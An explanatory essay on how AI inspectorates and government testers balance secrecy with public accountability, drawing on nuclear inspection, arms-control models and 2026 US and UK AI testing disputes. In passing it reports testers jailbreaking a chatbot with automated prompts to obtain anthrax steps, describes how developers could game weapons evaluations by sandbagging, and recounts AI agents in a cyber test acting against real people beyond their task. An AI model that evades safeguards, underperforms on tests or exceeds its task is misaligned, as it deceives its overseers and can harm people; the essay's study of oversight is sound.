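# Secrecy and public accountability in the oversight of advanced AI

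## What does it mean for a secretive body to be accountable?

Governments have begun to test advanced AI models for dangerous abilities, and some researchers want an international body to check whether states and companies keep to agreements about AI. The term *AI inspectorate* covers any public body that does either job. Its files could help an attacker, expose a state's military secrets or ruin a company, so it has to keep much of its work secret. But citizens and legislators expect a body with public powers to answer for what it does, and they cannot easily judge one whose evidence they may not see. Nuclear and chemical inspectors have faced this problem for decades, and so have the committees and courts that oversee intelligence services.

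Nuclear inspection is the clearest example. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), an autonomous body within the United Nations system, runs checks called *safeguards* to verify that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. For 2024 the IAEA reported more than 3,000 verification activities in the field, at over 1,300 facilities and other locations, and concluded that in 75 states "all nuclear material remained in peaceful activities". The announcement leaves out the measurements and inspection reports behind the conclusion for each state, so readers have to take the agency's word for it.

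AI has started to produce similar but messier cases. In June 2026 the US government asked OpenAI to limit the first release of its GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026). In early July an unnamed source cited in Axios' *Scoop* (2026) said that the administration had given the company a "green light" for a wide release after further tests by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's testing centre. A White House official denied this, saying that companies need no such permission. Axios gave no test results. If the official was right, there was no government decision for citizens to ask about.

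CAISI began under President Biden as the US AI Safety Institute and took the name CAISI in a rebranding covered by Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025). It became CAISSI in 2026, after President Trump issued an executive order for federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence", as TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new 'Super Intelligence Force'* explained. CAISSI makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified tests of their models, according to *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, a web page from its parent institute, NIST. Its British counterpart, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), also tests models before release, with the developers' consent.

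The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) inspects the 193 member states of the Chemical Weapons Convention and oversees the destruction of their declared stockpiles. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) includes the OPCW and the IAEA among the case studies it uses to draw lessons for AI agreements. An international AI inspectorate exists only in proposals by scholars, who have described institutions that would set standards, monitor compliance or detect unauthorised AI development. Any claim about how such a body would behave is therefore extrapolated from bodies that do other work.

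### Answering to someone

People use the word "accountability" for almost anything good in government. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), the Dutch scholar of public administration Mark Bovens complained that it had come to resemble "a dustbin filled with good intentions", and proposed a narrower meaning that an observer can check against the facts. He defined accountability as a relationship in which an actor, either a person or an organisation, has to answer to a forum, such as a minister, court, parliament or audit office. The actor informs the forum about its conduct and justifies it. The forum then asks whether the information is adequate or the conduct legitimate. Finally, the forum passes judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

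Scholars disagree about whether that last element belongs in the definition. Some think reporting and debate are enough. Bovens includes it because the possibility of consequences, even if nobody ever imposes them, separates being held to account from handing over information as a courtesy. He avoids the word "sanction", though. In many countries an ombudsman cannot punish anyone but still gets people redress, and an audit office that uncovers waste usually relies on parliament to press the minister, who then presses the agency. In secret work, if an overseer with a security clearance finds a fault, cannot correct it and may not tell anyone who could, the third stage is missing, however thorough the briefings were.

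An inspectorate can be both an actor and part of a forum in this relationship. When a government declares its uranium to the IAEA, the government is the actor and the agency is part of the forum, though the UN Security Council, not the agency, can impose penalties. When the agency's Director General reports to its Board of Governors, the agency is the actor. Secrecy does less harm between inspectors and those they inspect, because the inspectors see the evidence or at least know what they have asked for, but it is harder to say who can judge the inspectors.

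Bovens's definition does not require a public audience. Dawn's *IAEA report calls on Iran to fully cooperate, let inspections resume* (2026) describes a confidential report that the IAEA's Director General sent to member states in June 2026, pressing Iran to account for its enriched uranium. The public knows about it because Reuters saw it. Governments argue over such reports at Board meetings. In its *U.S. Statement* (2025) to one meeting, the U.S. delegation took note of a report, asked for its publication and replied to what the Russian ambassador had said that morning. Another report on Iran, by the IAEA (2025), stayed restricted until the Board met on 20 November 2025. These documents mostly concern Iran's conduct, so the Board is judging Iran at least as much as the agency. But the Board also chooses the Director General, by a two-thirds majority and subject to the approval of all the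 member states, so a Director General who loses its confidence may face consequences.

The United States and the Soviet Union, and later Russia, went further under START I, a treaty to reduce long-range nuclear weapons. Their diplomats, officers and technical experts met in a joint commission to deal with doubts about compliance. The proceedings were confidential, and each side passed agreed outcomes to its own agencies. Wasil and colleagues report that the two governments settled their disputes in the commission and through diplomatic channels. Each government could question the other and retaliate, which their citizens could not do.

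A body can also be transparent without being accountable. *Transparency* means that information about a body is available to people outside it. Bovens denies that this amounts to accountability, because no particular forum has to examine the information. An inspectorate could publish every test log and never have to answer a question about them. He does call openness a prerequisite, since a forum without information has nothing to judge. A body can therefore keep its evidence from the public and still be accountable to a forum, provided that forum can see the evidence.

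Reporting to a superior does not settle whether a body is accountable, either. Bovens separates accountability from control, which includes orders and incentives that shape conduct in advance. According to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026), two former officials, speaking anonymously, said that CAISSI had received a request to report informally to a White House office. If that office asks the testers to explain work they have done, it acts as a forum for accountability. If it tells them which findings to soften, as some critics fear, it is exercising control. A private channel makes it hard for anyone else to tell which is happening.

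### What there is to open

A demand for "more transparency" leaves out what the body should be transparent about. For an inspectorate there are four candidates, and it can open some while closing others:

- **Rules**: what the body may inspect, what counts as a violation or a dangerous result, and who may withhold what.
- **Procedures**: how the work is done in practice, such as how inspectors choose sites or how long testers have with a model.
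- **Findings**: the conclusions, for instance that a state has complied. A *hazardous capability finding* is the conclusion that a model can give serious help with, say, a cyberattack.
- **Underlying data**: the measurements, camera images, test questions and model answers from which inspectors drew the conclusion.

The findings most people want to see can mean very little without the rules behind them. In the IAEA's statement for 2024, 75 states received the conclusion that *all* their nuclear material remained in peaceful use. For another 61 with the same two agreements in force (a comprehensive safeguards agreement and an additional protocol, which gives inspectors more information and access to more places), the agency could say this only of *declared* material, because it was still evaluating whether they had any undeclared material or activities. Someone who did not know the rules could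 easily read the two phrases as equivalent. A year later the two groups numbered 75 and 63, according to the EEAS, the European Union's diplomatic service. The agency also drew no conclusion about 15 states with little or no nuclear material, because they still had an old form of agreement that its Board had judged too weak in 2005. All of this is public, so outsiders can judge how far to rely on a conclusion without seeing a single measurement.

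Procedures serve a similar purpose in AI testing. Before the release of GPT-5.5, an earlier OpenAI model, AISI could not properly test whether the final version of the model's safeguards worked, and Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) objected that the public was left with only OpenAI's assurance. If readers had known only that AISI had tested the model, they would have assumed that it had completed this check.

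Disclosure generally becomes more dangerous as it moves from rules to data, but a cheat can learn from a published procedure what inspectors overlook, and an attacker can learn from a finding alone which model to steal.

### Shallow and deep secrets

Secrets also differ in whether outsiders know that they exist. In *Deep Secrecy*, the legal scholar David Pozen (2010) gives the example of an agency that holds photographs of detainee abuse. The photographs are a *shallow secret* if outsiders know that the agency is withholding them but not what they show, and a *deep secret* if outsiders have no idea that they exist. The sociologist Kim Lane Scheppele had drawn the distinction in 1988 for disputes between private parties, and her reason for it also applies to governments. People who know that information is missing can ask for it, search for it or complain, while people who don't know cannot,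 however vigilant they are.

Scheppele had in mind one keeper and one target, but a state has many offices and citizens. Some of them may know a fact that others only suspect and the rest cannot imagine. Pozen therefore treats a secret's depth as a matter of degree and measures it in four ways. He illustrates these with an imagined CIA plot to assassinate a foreign prime minister.

The first is how many people know that there is a secret. Each additional person might leak it or piece fragments of it together. The second is what sorts of people know. Telling a handful of Justice Department lawyers would change the plot's prospects more than telling the same number of extra CIA officers, because the lawyers' job is to enforce the law and they would probably object. The third is how much they know, which can range from a vague sense that something is going on to an outline of the plan and some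 idea of how to find out the rest. The fourth is when they know. Pozen would call the plot a deep secret even if the whole country learned of it right after the killing, because by then nobody could influence the decision.

Suppose a testing centre finds, a week before a model's release, that the model gives serious help with cyberattacks. If only the testers and the developer know, the secret is deep. The centre could make it much shallower by telling a legislative committee that a forthcoming model had produced a hazardous result, without revealing the model's name or the method of attack. The same briefing six months after the release would do far less to reduce the secrecy.

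Pozen also discusses *second-order publicity*, which is openness about the rules and reasons for secrecy while the secrets themselves stay closed. The American rules for classifying documents are in a published executive order. Such rules alert people only to the kinds of secret they would expect the rules to cover. During the Second World War, Americans knew that the military was keeping its plans secret, but they had no reason to suspect that their government was conducting radiation experiments on human subjects. Almost any secret looks shallow if one describes it broadly enough, an underlying problem to which Pozen admits he has no general answer. An AI inspectorate that announces "we keep some test results confidential" gives some notice, but perhaps not of a result that nobody outside had thought possible.

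A record of past publication gives a different kind of notice. In August 2026 Congress began to ask why CAISSI had stopped releasing its reports on how safely certain AI systems performed, the Associated Press reported. Congress could ask because CAISSI had released such reports before. Pozen thinks deep secrets are much harder to defend than shallow ones, a claim that rests on wider arguments about when secrecy can be justified.

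### The possible forums

Bovens sorts forums into political, legal, administrative, professional and social ones, and says the list is open. For an inspectorate, the possible forums are member states, legislatures, courts, cleared overseers, experts and the public.

An international body would most naturally answer to its member states. The IAEA's Board has 35 of them. Thirteen hold their seats because of their advanced nuclear technology, and the General Conference of all members elects the other 22 to two-year terms. The OPCW's members elect an Executive Council of 41 states. These governments can question the inspectors and influence who leads them. But the inspectors also inspect these governments, so some of them have a reason to want a weak agency.

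Legislatures matter most for national bodies, whose officials they can summon and whose budgets they can change. Pozen adds that a legislature contains rival parties that gain from exposing each other, an incentive a single government department lacks. Courts judge by detailed legal standards, and Bovens considers legal accountability the least ambiguous kind. But someone has to bring a case, and people can't sue over a secret they don't know about.

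*Cleared overseers* are legislators, judges, inspectors general or experts who are allowed to see secret material so they can check the body that holds it. They can examine evidence that can't be presented in an open hearing, but everyone else must then trust them. Experts without a clearance can still judge published methods. Sayash Kapoor, who studies how to evaluate AI agents, told the Associated Press that a test which checks only whether an agent booked the right flight can miss a serious mistake the agent made along the way. An expert who saw the test's finding but not its procedure could not raise that objection.

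These forums want different information and apply different standards, which Bovens calls the problem of many eyes. An inspectorate may satisfy the governments on its board but fail a court's test of legality. Bovens also describes a problem of many hands, in which outsiders cannot tell which official contributed what to a decision, and secrecy can only make that worse.

The public is the most doubtful forum of the six. Bovens (2005) accepted that public managers might answer to the general public, a "more virtual entity" than a court or a parliament. Two years later he questioned whether reporting to citizens and interest groups was full accountability, since they often cannot pass judgement or impose consequences, and there is no single body for the agency to report to. Citizens mostly act through the people they elect. If an inspectorate is secretive, citizens therefore depend on another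 forum having seen the evidence, and they need to know enough about that forum to tell whether it did its job.

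## What would an AI inspectorate have to keep secret, and from whom?

Attackers, rival companies and foreign governments can read anything an AI inspectorate publishes. The inspectorate can be more open with a smaller audience. A developer has to know that its model helps people make weapons in order to fix it, but should not see the questions that inspectors will ask next time. Anyone who says that something must stay secret should therefore also say who would misuse it, and how. The answers differ for findings from data centre inspections, results from model tests, and information about companies' business that the inspectorate learns along the way.

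### What inspectors learn in a data centre

Companies train and run advanced AI models on thousands of specialised chips in data centres. To verify an agreement about AI, inspectors might count the chips, study how the operator has connected them and check records of the work they did. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) lists what else inspectors could learn: how quickly the state can bring computing power into use, where its bottlenecks are, which sites do national-security work and how a leading AI company organises its training.

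The simplest harm from disclosure is a physical attack. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 report from the University of Oxford, expect armed forces that depend on AI chips to resist revealing where all of them are. A rival state that knows which buildings hold the chips can add them to its list of targets and, in a war, destroy or disable computing power that the other side needs. The information stays useful until the operator moves the chips, which could take years.

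Records of the chips' work do harm more slowly. Even a series of reports confirming only that a cluster has followed the rules may show how often a company runs experiments. Daley expects analysts to combine such records with electricity use, satellite images, hiring and publications to work out a company's schedule. They can also keep the records and analyze them again with better AI, so when the inspected state hands over the records, it has to allow for the possibility that they will reveal more later.

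A model's *weights* are the numbers set during its training, and anyone who copies them has the model. A thief can run it without paying to train it, and can retrain it to remove its safeguards. The owner cannot recall the copy. The weights stay sensitive as long as the model can do things that freely available models cannot.

The best protection against a leak from an inspectorate is for it never to hold a model's weights, and it may not need its own copy. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe tests inside a protected part of a chip, which runs only code that both sides have approved and hides each side's data from the other. They warn, however, that existing chips may not withstand an attack by a well-resourced state.

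Inspectors will also find security weaknesses, such as a badly protected network or a chip that someone could tamper with. An intruder can directly use a description of a flaw that hasn't been fixed. The description usually stops being useful once the operator fixes the flaw, but a flaw in a chip's design could last as long as the chips do.

### Dangerous findings and test questions

In 2026 four experts at AISI, the British testing institute, tried to get a chatbot to explain how to produce anthrax. It refused at first. They then used a custom algorithm to send it thousands of prompts until it gave them a list of materials and step-by-step instructions, according to *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, a New York Times report carried by The Indian Express. The newspaper agreed not to name the model.

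Readers of that article learned that someone had got past a chatbot's safeguards, and roughly how, which is probably of little use to a terrorist. If he had the model's name, he would know which one to try, and the algorithm would help him succeed. If he had the instructions, he wouldn't need a model at all. The name becomes less sensitive once the developer has fixed the fault, but the developer can't fix copies of the weights that people have already downloaded. A working recipe for a biological weapon could stay dangerous for decades.

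Test questions need protection for a different reason. If they appear online, a developer may accidentally include them in its training data, and the model may then answer from memory, so its score will overstate what it can do. A developer who wants a model to look harmless could also deliberately train it to fail the questions about weapons, or to refuse the exact prompts testers use while still helping people who phrase their requests differently. Harack and colleagues therefore advise states to keep at least parts of their tests secret from developers and from each other.

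The inspectorate has to replace a leaked question, because the question doesn't become safe again as a repaired flaw does. It can publish retired questions if they contain nothing dangerous. Some might, because tests can draw on national-security information, an ability the AI Security Institute has named as an advantage of state-backed testers. For example, a question about a nerve agent could reveal what a government knows about it.

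### Commercial secrets

A company's training methods are probably its most valuable commercial secrets. A competitor who learns how the company prepares its data can skip the failed experiments the company paid for. The secret keeps its value until competitors work out the method themselves or find a better one. News of an unreleased product loses its value at the launch, but before then competitors can change their plans and investors can trade on it. A competitor with a list of the company's customers knows whom to approach, and the list would also interest foreign spies if it included an intelligence agency.

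The Biological Weapons Convention bans biological weapons but has no formal system of inspection, partly, according to Harack and colleagues, because inspectors would have had to gather information about civilian biotechnology, including trade secrets. Daley also points to disputes over export controls and biodefence research. He cites Vaynman and Volpe's *Dual Use Deception* (2023), which compares biotechnology with missiles in fixed silos. A silo is hard to mistake for anything else, while a fermenter can make beer, vaccines or a biological agent. A large computing cluster falls between the two because it is easy to see but may do commercial, scientific and military work on the same chips.

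A company can also punish a leak by withholding its next model, since AISI has no legal power to demand it (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026, *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*). It is less clear whether a promise of confidentiality makes companies reveal more.

Nobody has measured how long secrets of these kinds last, and the periods below are rough judgements.

| Information | How disclosure does harm | Who would exploit it | How long it stays sensitive |
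|---|---|---|---|
| Verification: chip locations and layouts | Shows which buildings to attack and where capacity is short | Foreign armed forces and intelligence services | Until the operator moves or rebuilds, often years |
| Verification: workload records | Show the pace and perhaps the purpose of projects | Rival states and companies | Years, and later analysis may reveal more |
| Verification: model weights | A thief can run and alter the model without training it | States, criminals, rival companies | As long as the model outperforms freely available ones |
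| Verification: security weaknesses | Give intruders a way in | States and criminals | Until the operator repairs them |
| Capability findings: name of a vulnerable model | Tells attackers where to try | Criminals, terrorists, hostile states | Until the developer fixes it; indefinitely if people have downloaded the weights |
| Capability findings: test questions | Scores stop showing what the model can do | Developers, sometimes without meaning to | Until the inspectorate retires the question |
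| Capability findings: working attack or weapon recipe | Gives usable help at once | Criminals, terrorists, hostile states | Cyberattack: until defenders close the hole. Weapon: possibly decades |
| Commercial: training methods | Competitors copy them at no cost | Rival companies and foreign states | Until competitors catch up |
| Commercial: customers | Competitors approach them; spies learn who uses what | Rival companies, intelligence services | The length of the contract, or longer for secret agencies |
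| Commercial: unreleased products | Competitors adjust their plans; investors trade on the news | Rival companies and investors | Until the launch |

### How much monitoring can a state bear?

An inspected state can't withhold everything in the table, because the inspectors need some of it to do their work. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, the political scientists Coe and Vaynman (2019) model when both sides can get what they need. In the model, one state might secretly build up its arms, and another wants to be sure that it doesn't. A deal would spare both of them an arms race or a war. But monitoring has to detect cheating well enough to deter it, which they call the transparency requirement. It also must not reveal so much that the monitoring state would rather attack, or arm itself, than keep the deal, which they call the security requirement.

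Two states can make a deal without inspectors if spies and satellites already provide enough monitoring to deter cheating. Otherwise, a deal is feasible only when the inspected state can accept that much monitoring without endangering its security.

A simplified version of their formula shows what moves the minimum. Let τ be the chance that monitoring catches a cheat in a given period, and λ the chance that the secret programme succeeds in that period. G is what the cheat gains from success, compared with getting caught and punished, k is the cost of trying, and S is the largest reward that the deal can offer for compliance. If one ignores the discount on future gains, cheating doesn't pay when:

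[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λG − k

The left side is the reward the cheat can expect to lose, either because the programme succeeds and everyone sees the new weapons, or because it hasn't succeeded yet and the monitors find it. The right side is the expected profit from trying. With invented values of 10 for S, 60 for G, 1 for k and 10 per cent for λ, monitoring has to catch a cheat with a probability of at least 44 per cent. If better technology raises λ to 12 per cent and nothing else changes, that minimum rises to 57 per cent. Rapid progress in AI would therefore require closer monitoring, even if nobody's intentions changed.

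Coe and Vaynman also show that if monitoring revealed only whether a state was cheating, a deal would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat, because the two states could increase the monitoring until it was good enough. The obstacle is the other information that inspectors pick up. The problem is worse when a state keeps other secrets in the same place as the thing it has agreed to limit, as it would at a military base.

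Coe and Vaynman's starkest case is Iraq, which had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but kept obstructing the most intrusive inspections. They argue that Iraq believed the United States would use what the inspectors saw to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. Other governments took the obstruction as a sign that Iraq still had something to hide, and this contributed to the 2003 war.

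The model assumes that both states know all the relevant values except whether the other is cheating. In practice governments have to guess at these values and then argue about them. In early 1963 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year to verify a complete ban on nuclear tests, while the United States wanted seven. Daley notes that neither number came from a technical expert. Each was a political judgement about how much doubt a government could accept. The treaty they signed later that year left out underground tests, the kind that required inspections. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* raises an earlier obstacle, which is that both sides have to want a deal.

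### Checking a cluster for a forbidden training run

Suppose that the United States and China agree to declare in advance any training run that uses more than a set amount of computing power, an example that Daley works through. Inspectors want to know whether a known cluster of chips is carrying out an undeclared run. Scher and Thiergart describe how they could check, and each step would reveal something else as well:

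1. Inspectors count the chips and install cameras to make sure that none leave. They learn where the cluster is and how large it is.
2. They rule out sites that could not support a large run. To do this they need to know what kinds of chips a site has and how many. They can't safely ignore small sites, because several of them could train one model together.
3. The operator hands over a register of what the chips have done, and the inspectors run part of the work again to see whether the register is true. For this they need the operator's code and data, so Scher and Thiergart propose doing it in a data centre that both sides trust not to leak.
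4. They add up the hours. If the declared work accounts for enough of the chips' time, too little is left over for a forbidden run.

In a hypothetical example, a cluster of 20,000 chips can supply 14.4 million chip-hours in 30 days. If the operator can account for 10 million, the remaining 4.4 million are too few for a forbidden run that would take 5 million. But a second cluster with the same remainder would bring the total to 8.8 million, enough for the run if the two clusters work together. Inspectors therefore need the figures for every cluster, and with each one they learn more about what the country can do. With a better algorithm, a run below the compute limit can also produce a model that the limit was meant to prevent.

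Inspectors would need less information if the operator restricted what the cluster can do. Scher and Thiergart suggest slowing the connections between groups of, for example, 128 chips. The chips could still send text to users, but they could not efficiently exchange the much larger amounts of data that training across many groups requires. Inspectors would need to visit the site and monitor the equipment, but not see any code. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, the inspected state could then tolerate more monitoring because the monitoring would reveal less. However, the operator would have to give up large training runs on those chips, including permitted ones.

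Harack and colleagues are fairly optimistic about such checks. They think the severity of the trade-off depends on how sensitive the information is, how much of it has nothing to do with compliance, and how much the other side's spies already know. They advise states to keep AI data centres away from secret military equipment, so that later inspections expose less. They judge that states could not verify rules about computing in data centres today, but probably could after five years of serious effort, partly with cryptographic tools. They are much less optimistic about verifying rules on AI-enabled weapons.

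Daley is more doubtful, because the software that finds a forbidden run in the data can also find things the operator never meant to reveal. A state that fears this will hand over less data. The other side will then be less sure that the state is complying, and its politicians will demand closer inspection, which makes the fear worse. He calls it a conjecture that monitors can separate evidence of compliance from everything else when a hostile state is trying to extract more. Nobody has run such a system at full scale, so the disagreement is partly about untested engineering. Until someone does, an inspected state has good reason to assume that it will give away more than the agreement requires.

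### When "security" is a weak reason

These are real reasons for secrecy, but an inspectorate can easily apply them too broadly. Suppose it tests whether a model can break into computer networks, and the model completes 40 per cent of the tasks. If the model is already on sale, an attacker would learn little from that score that he couldn't learn by trying the model. Publishing the method, such as how many attempts the testers allowed and which tools the model had, lets other scientists judge the score, and it helps someone cheat only if it reveals the questions. The questions should stay secret while they are in use, and a working attack should stay secret at least until defenders can stop it. But the danger of publishing the attack doesn't justify withholding the score.

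Sometimes nobody identifies any harm that sharing a model would cause. In September 2026 the White House reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until US authorities had tested them. A senior US official explained to Politico that "they're American companies", according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. That may be a reason for the United States to test the models first, but it doesn't explain what harm British testers would do with them. In October the British AI minister said AISI was now testing the latest generation of models, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*.

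Secrecy can also protect inspectors from embarrassment. The AI Security Institute (AISI) could have used it that way in 2026, when AI agents with internet access took sustained action against real people during one of its cyber tests, well beyond their task. Instead, AISI published a report on the incident in August and paused its riskiest cyber tests. In *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), it then described the changes it had made, including tighter limits on internet access and live monitoring of tests, hoping to help others who do similar work. A less candid agency could have withheld the incident as a security matter. It is impossible to know how many agencies have done so, because incidents they successfully hide are not counted.

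Scientists also want openness, because they trust a result more when someone else has repeated the test and got the same answer. Raconteur's *Inside the UK's AI Security Institute* described tests of 22 models in which testers could get around the safeguards of every model, but the results did not name the models. This is useful as a general warning, but without the names, another laboratory can't repeat the test on the same model, and a hospital can't tell whether it is using one of the worse ones. Testing bodies in different countries also use different methods, so two of them can disagree about a model without either having made a mistake.

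Much of the testing process can be public even if the test questions are secret. Harack and colleagues want developers of verification tools to publish the software and procedures. They also want researchers to find ways to check that a secret test measures what its owner claims. Daley proposes that testers agree in advance on the threats they are testing for, disclose who pays them and let independent experts repeat the work. For the most sensitive tests, he proposes a panel of experts who have security clearances or whom both sides trust. The panel would keep the methods secret but publish the conclusions and the range of uncertainty.

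He has a historical reason for wanting the uncertainty published. During the arguments over a nuclear test ban, opponents pointed out that a state could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity. The technique was real, but its effectiveness was hard to estimate, and opponents relied on the assumptions that suited them best. If the calculations behind such a claim are secret, outsiders can't tell a serious gap in verification from an excuse for rejecting the agreement, but publishing every detail would show a state how to cheat.

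Defenders have a more urgent claim to information. In April 2026 Anthropic announced a model called Mythos but withheld it from the public for fear that it could find and exploit flaws in computer networks around the world. The Indian Express reported that AISI published its own findings six days later and that security experts cited them widely. A government can also warn people privately. The UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* lists AI companies, national-security partners and foreign counterparts among those who hear about AISI's findings. But any business or hospital with a computer network might need to prepare for better cyberattacks, and no government can brief all of them in confidence.

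The value of a public warning depends on what defenders can do with it. If they learn that models have become better at finding software flaws, they can repair their systems sooner, and attackers may well have noticed the improvement already. A warning that models can help with biological weapons may lead a government to tighten controls on dangerous materials. Also publishing instructions for making such a weapon would help attackers much more than defenders, since a vaccine takes far longer to develop than a software update.

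## How secret is government testing of AI models today?

The US government used to publish some of its test results. In late 2024 the US AI Safety Institute and its British counterpart jointly released reports on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. In 2025 the US institute, by then renamed CAISI, published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The reports named the models and gave their scores, so other researchers could dispute the findings.

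In 2026 the government became much more secretive. In May it took down an announcement of its testing agreements with AI developers. It later reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing assessments, which led to the questions from Congress in August. Over the same months, officials wrote rules for reviewing models before release, which they have also withheld. Outsiders therefore can't see what the testers found, or use the rules to check whether the testers looked for the right dangers and treated companies alike.

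### From the June order to the August framework

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which gave federal agencies 60 days to prepare for more powerful AI models. Protect Democracy, an American non-profit, describes the order in the *Complaint* (2026) that opened its lawsuit. Agencies had to build a classified set of tests and choose a threshold above which a model would count as a "covered frontier model". They also had to write a voluntary framework under which a developer would ask the government whether a model was covered, give officials up to 30 days of exclusive access, and then let selected "trusted partners" use the model before everyone else.

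A law firm's summary on Mondaq notes that an earlier plan had allowed 90 days for the review, and that the order expressly does not authorise compulsory licensing of new models. The firm still thought companies might find it hard to refuse, since refusing could damage their reputation and attract national-security scrutiny. The Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* objects that the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US agency that intercepts foreign communications, helps set the standard for covered models and also decides which models meet it, with no outside check on either decision.

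Companies soon had reason to distrust the word "voluntary". On 12 June the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers export controls, sent Anthropic a directive that forced it to suspend two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, worldwide within ninety minutes. According to Protect Democracy, the government had never used this power to control access to an AI model before. The government then allowed some trusted partners to use Mythos 5, without naming them or explaining how it had chosen them, and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June.

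The directive was separate from the framework. The framework did not exist yet, but informal reviews had already begun. Forlini (2026) recounts in *White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that officials worked closely with OpenAI before it released GPT-5.6 on 9 July. Later that month, Google said it had given the government early access to its 3.5 Flash Cyber model.

On 3 August a White House official announced that the framework was finished, but would not say what it contained or when companies would start using it. The order had made the tests and the threshold classified, but not the framework, and policymakers had expected to see it, as Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported. The official said that just because things are unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". Anthropic, OpenAI and Google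 had already commented on a draft.

The next day White House staff went through the framework with leading AI companies, which agreed to it, according to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026). Smaller companies had to guess whether the rules would apply to their models. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) explained that foreign allies had the same problem, since only participating companies would get the details.

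Some of the contents leaked within hours. People briefed on the meetings told Axios that the framework covered closed-source models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, though it did not clearly define "state-of-the-art". A closed-source model is one that the developer does not let people download. According to press reports collected in Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff’s Motion* (2026), the developer would keep the model in a high-security environment during the 30 days, log who used it and restrict its own employees' access. Officials from several parts of the administration would review it.

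In Pozen's terms, the framework was a shallow secret, because outsiders knew that it existed and roughly what it did. Individual reviews can be much deeper secrets. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* pointed out in September that neither the government nor a company has to publish the results or even say that a review took place. The public learned from OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that officials were reviewing the company's Astra model. He called the process "productive", and outsiders know little else about it.

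### Asking for the rules

Outsiders could ask for the framework because they knew it existed. The Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) gives anyone the right to request records from federal agencies, which must release them unless one of nine exemptions applies. On 7 August Protect Democracy sent the same request to the Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD), the Office of Science and Technology Policy, the Treasury and the Commerce Department's export-control bureau. It asked for the text of the framework, the names of the companies involved and the legal authority for the reviews, but not for the classified tests or the threshold.

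The request also covered GOLD EAGLE, a clearinghouse that the White House had announced in July to help companies and agencies find and repair software flaws. The announcement did not name the participants or state their terms. GOLD EAGLE seems to depend on a 2015 law, due to expire on 30 September, that protects companies from lawsuits when they share information about cyberattacks. A senior official had said that the programme would be "fundamentally challenged" without a renewal. If Protect Democracy is right that legislators had not seen the terms either, Congress had to decide whether to renew that protection without knowing how the programme worked.

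ONCD replied on 17 August that it would need more than 20 days because of limited resources. Protect Democracy sued on 1 September and asked the court to order the agencies to hand over the records by the end of the month. It argued that a slow answer would be useless, since developers release new models every few weeks or months and each release could bring another decision under the hidden rules.

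The Office of Science and Technology Policy had released the first records by 15 September, 132 pages with nearly everything blacked out. Marcus (2026) reported in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* that he had learned little except that the office's director, Michael Kratsios, and the government's chief technology officer, Ethan Klein, were taking part in the discussions.

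Protect Democracy and the government reached an agreement that month, but the administration then declined to produce the key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. ONCD refused in a letter dated 30 October. The most detailed account of the refusal is *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026), from Bot Mutiny, a little-known news site that links to the letter. Before the letter, Protect Democracy had narrowed its request to the framework, the terms for GOLD EAGLE, the trusted partners and the legal authority. ONCD, answering for all four agencies, found 30 records totaling 60 pages and withheld every page.

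The letter came with a Vaughn index, a list in which an agency describes each record it is withholding and gives its legal reason. The entries fall into three groups:

| Record | Pages | Exemptions claimed |
|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", 31 July 2026 | 7 | 1, 3 and 5 |
| Draft executive order on AI security, 24 May 2026 | 7 | 5 |
| 28 messages to AI companies identifying trusted partners, 25 June to 17 September 2026 | 46 | 1, 3 and 4 |

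This list shows that the rules the government is withholding take up only seven pages, and that officials were approving partners before the framework was finished and after Protect Democracy had sued. The list includes no terms for taking part in GOLD EAGLE, and it doesn't show whether the agencies have no such document or failed to find one.

### The reasons for withholding sixty pages

**Exemption 1** protects information that officials have properly classified in the interest of national security. According to Bot Mutiny, ONCD wrote that disclosure could be expected to cause "grave damage to national security". That is hard to reconcile with August, when the official spoke of the framework as unclassified, but officials may have classified it afterwards. President Obama's 2009 executive order on classification lets them do so even after someone has requested a document, if a senior official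 takes part and they consider each document separately. The order also forbids them to classify anything to hide a violation of the law or prevent embarrassment.

The framework may also contain a few classified details, such as the threshold for covered models. FOIA would then normally require the agency to remove those details and release the rest. Protect Democracy's *Combined FOIA Requests* (2026) asked the agencies to describe how much of any mixed document they could not release. ONCD answered that it could not reasonably separate out anything for release from any of the 30 records. That would be surprising for the framework, which also has to cover matters such as nondisclosure and intellectual property. Companies have also read at least a draft, and it would matter whether the employees who read it had security clearances, since officials may not show classified information to people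 without them.

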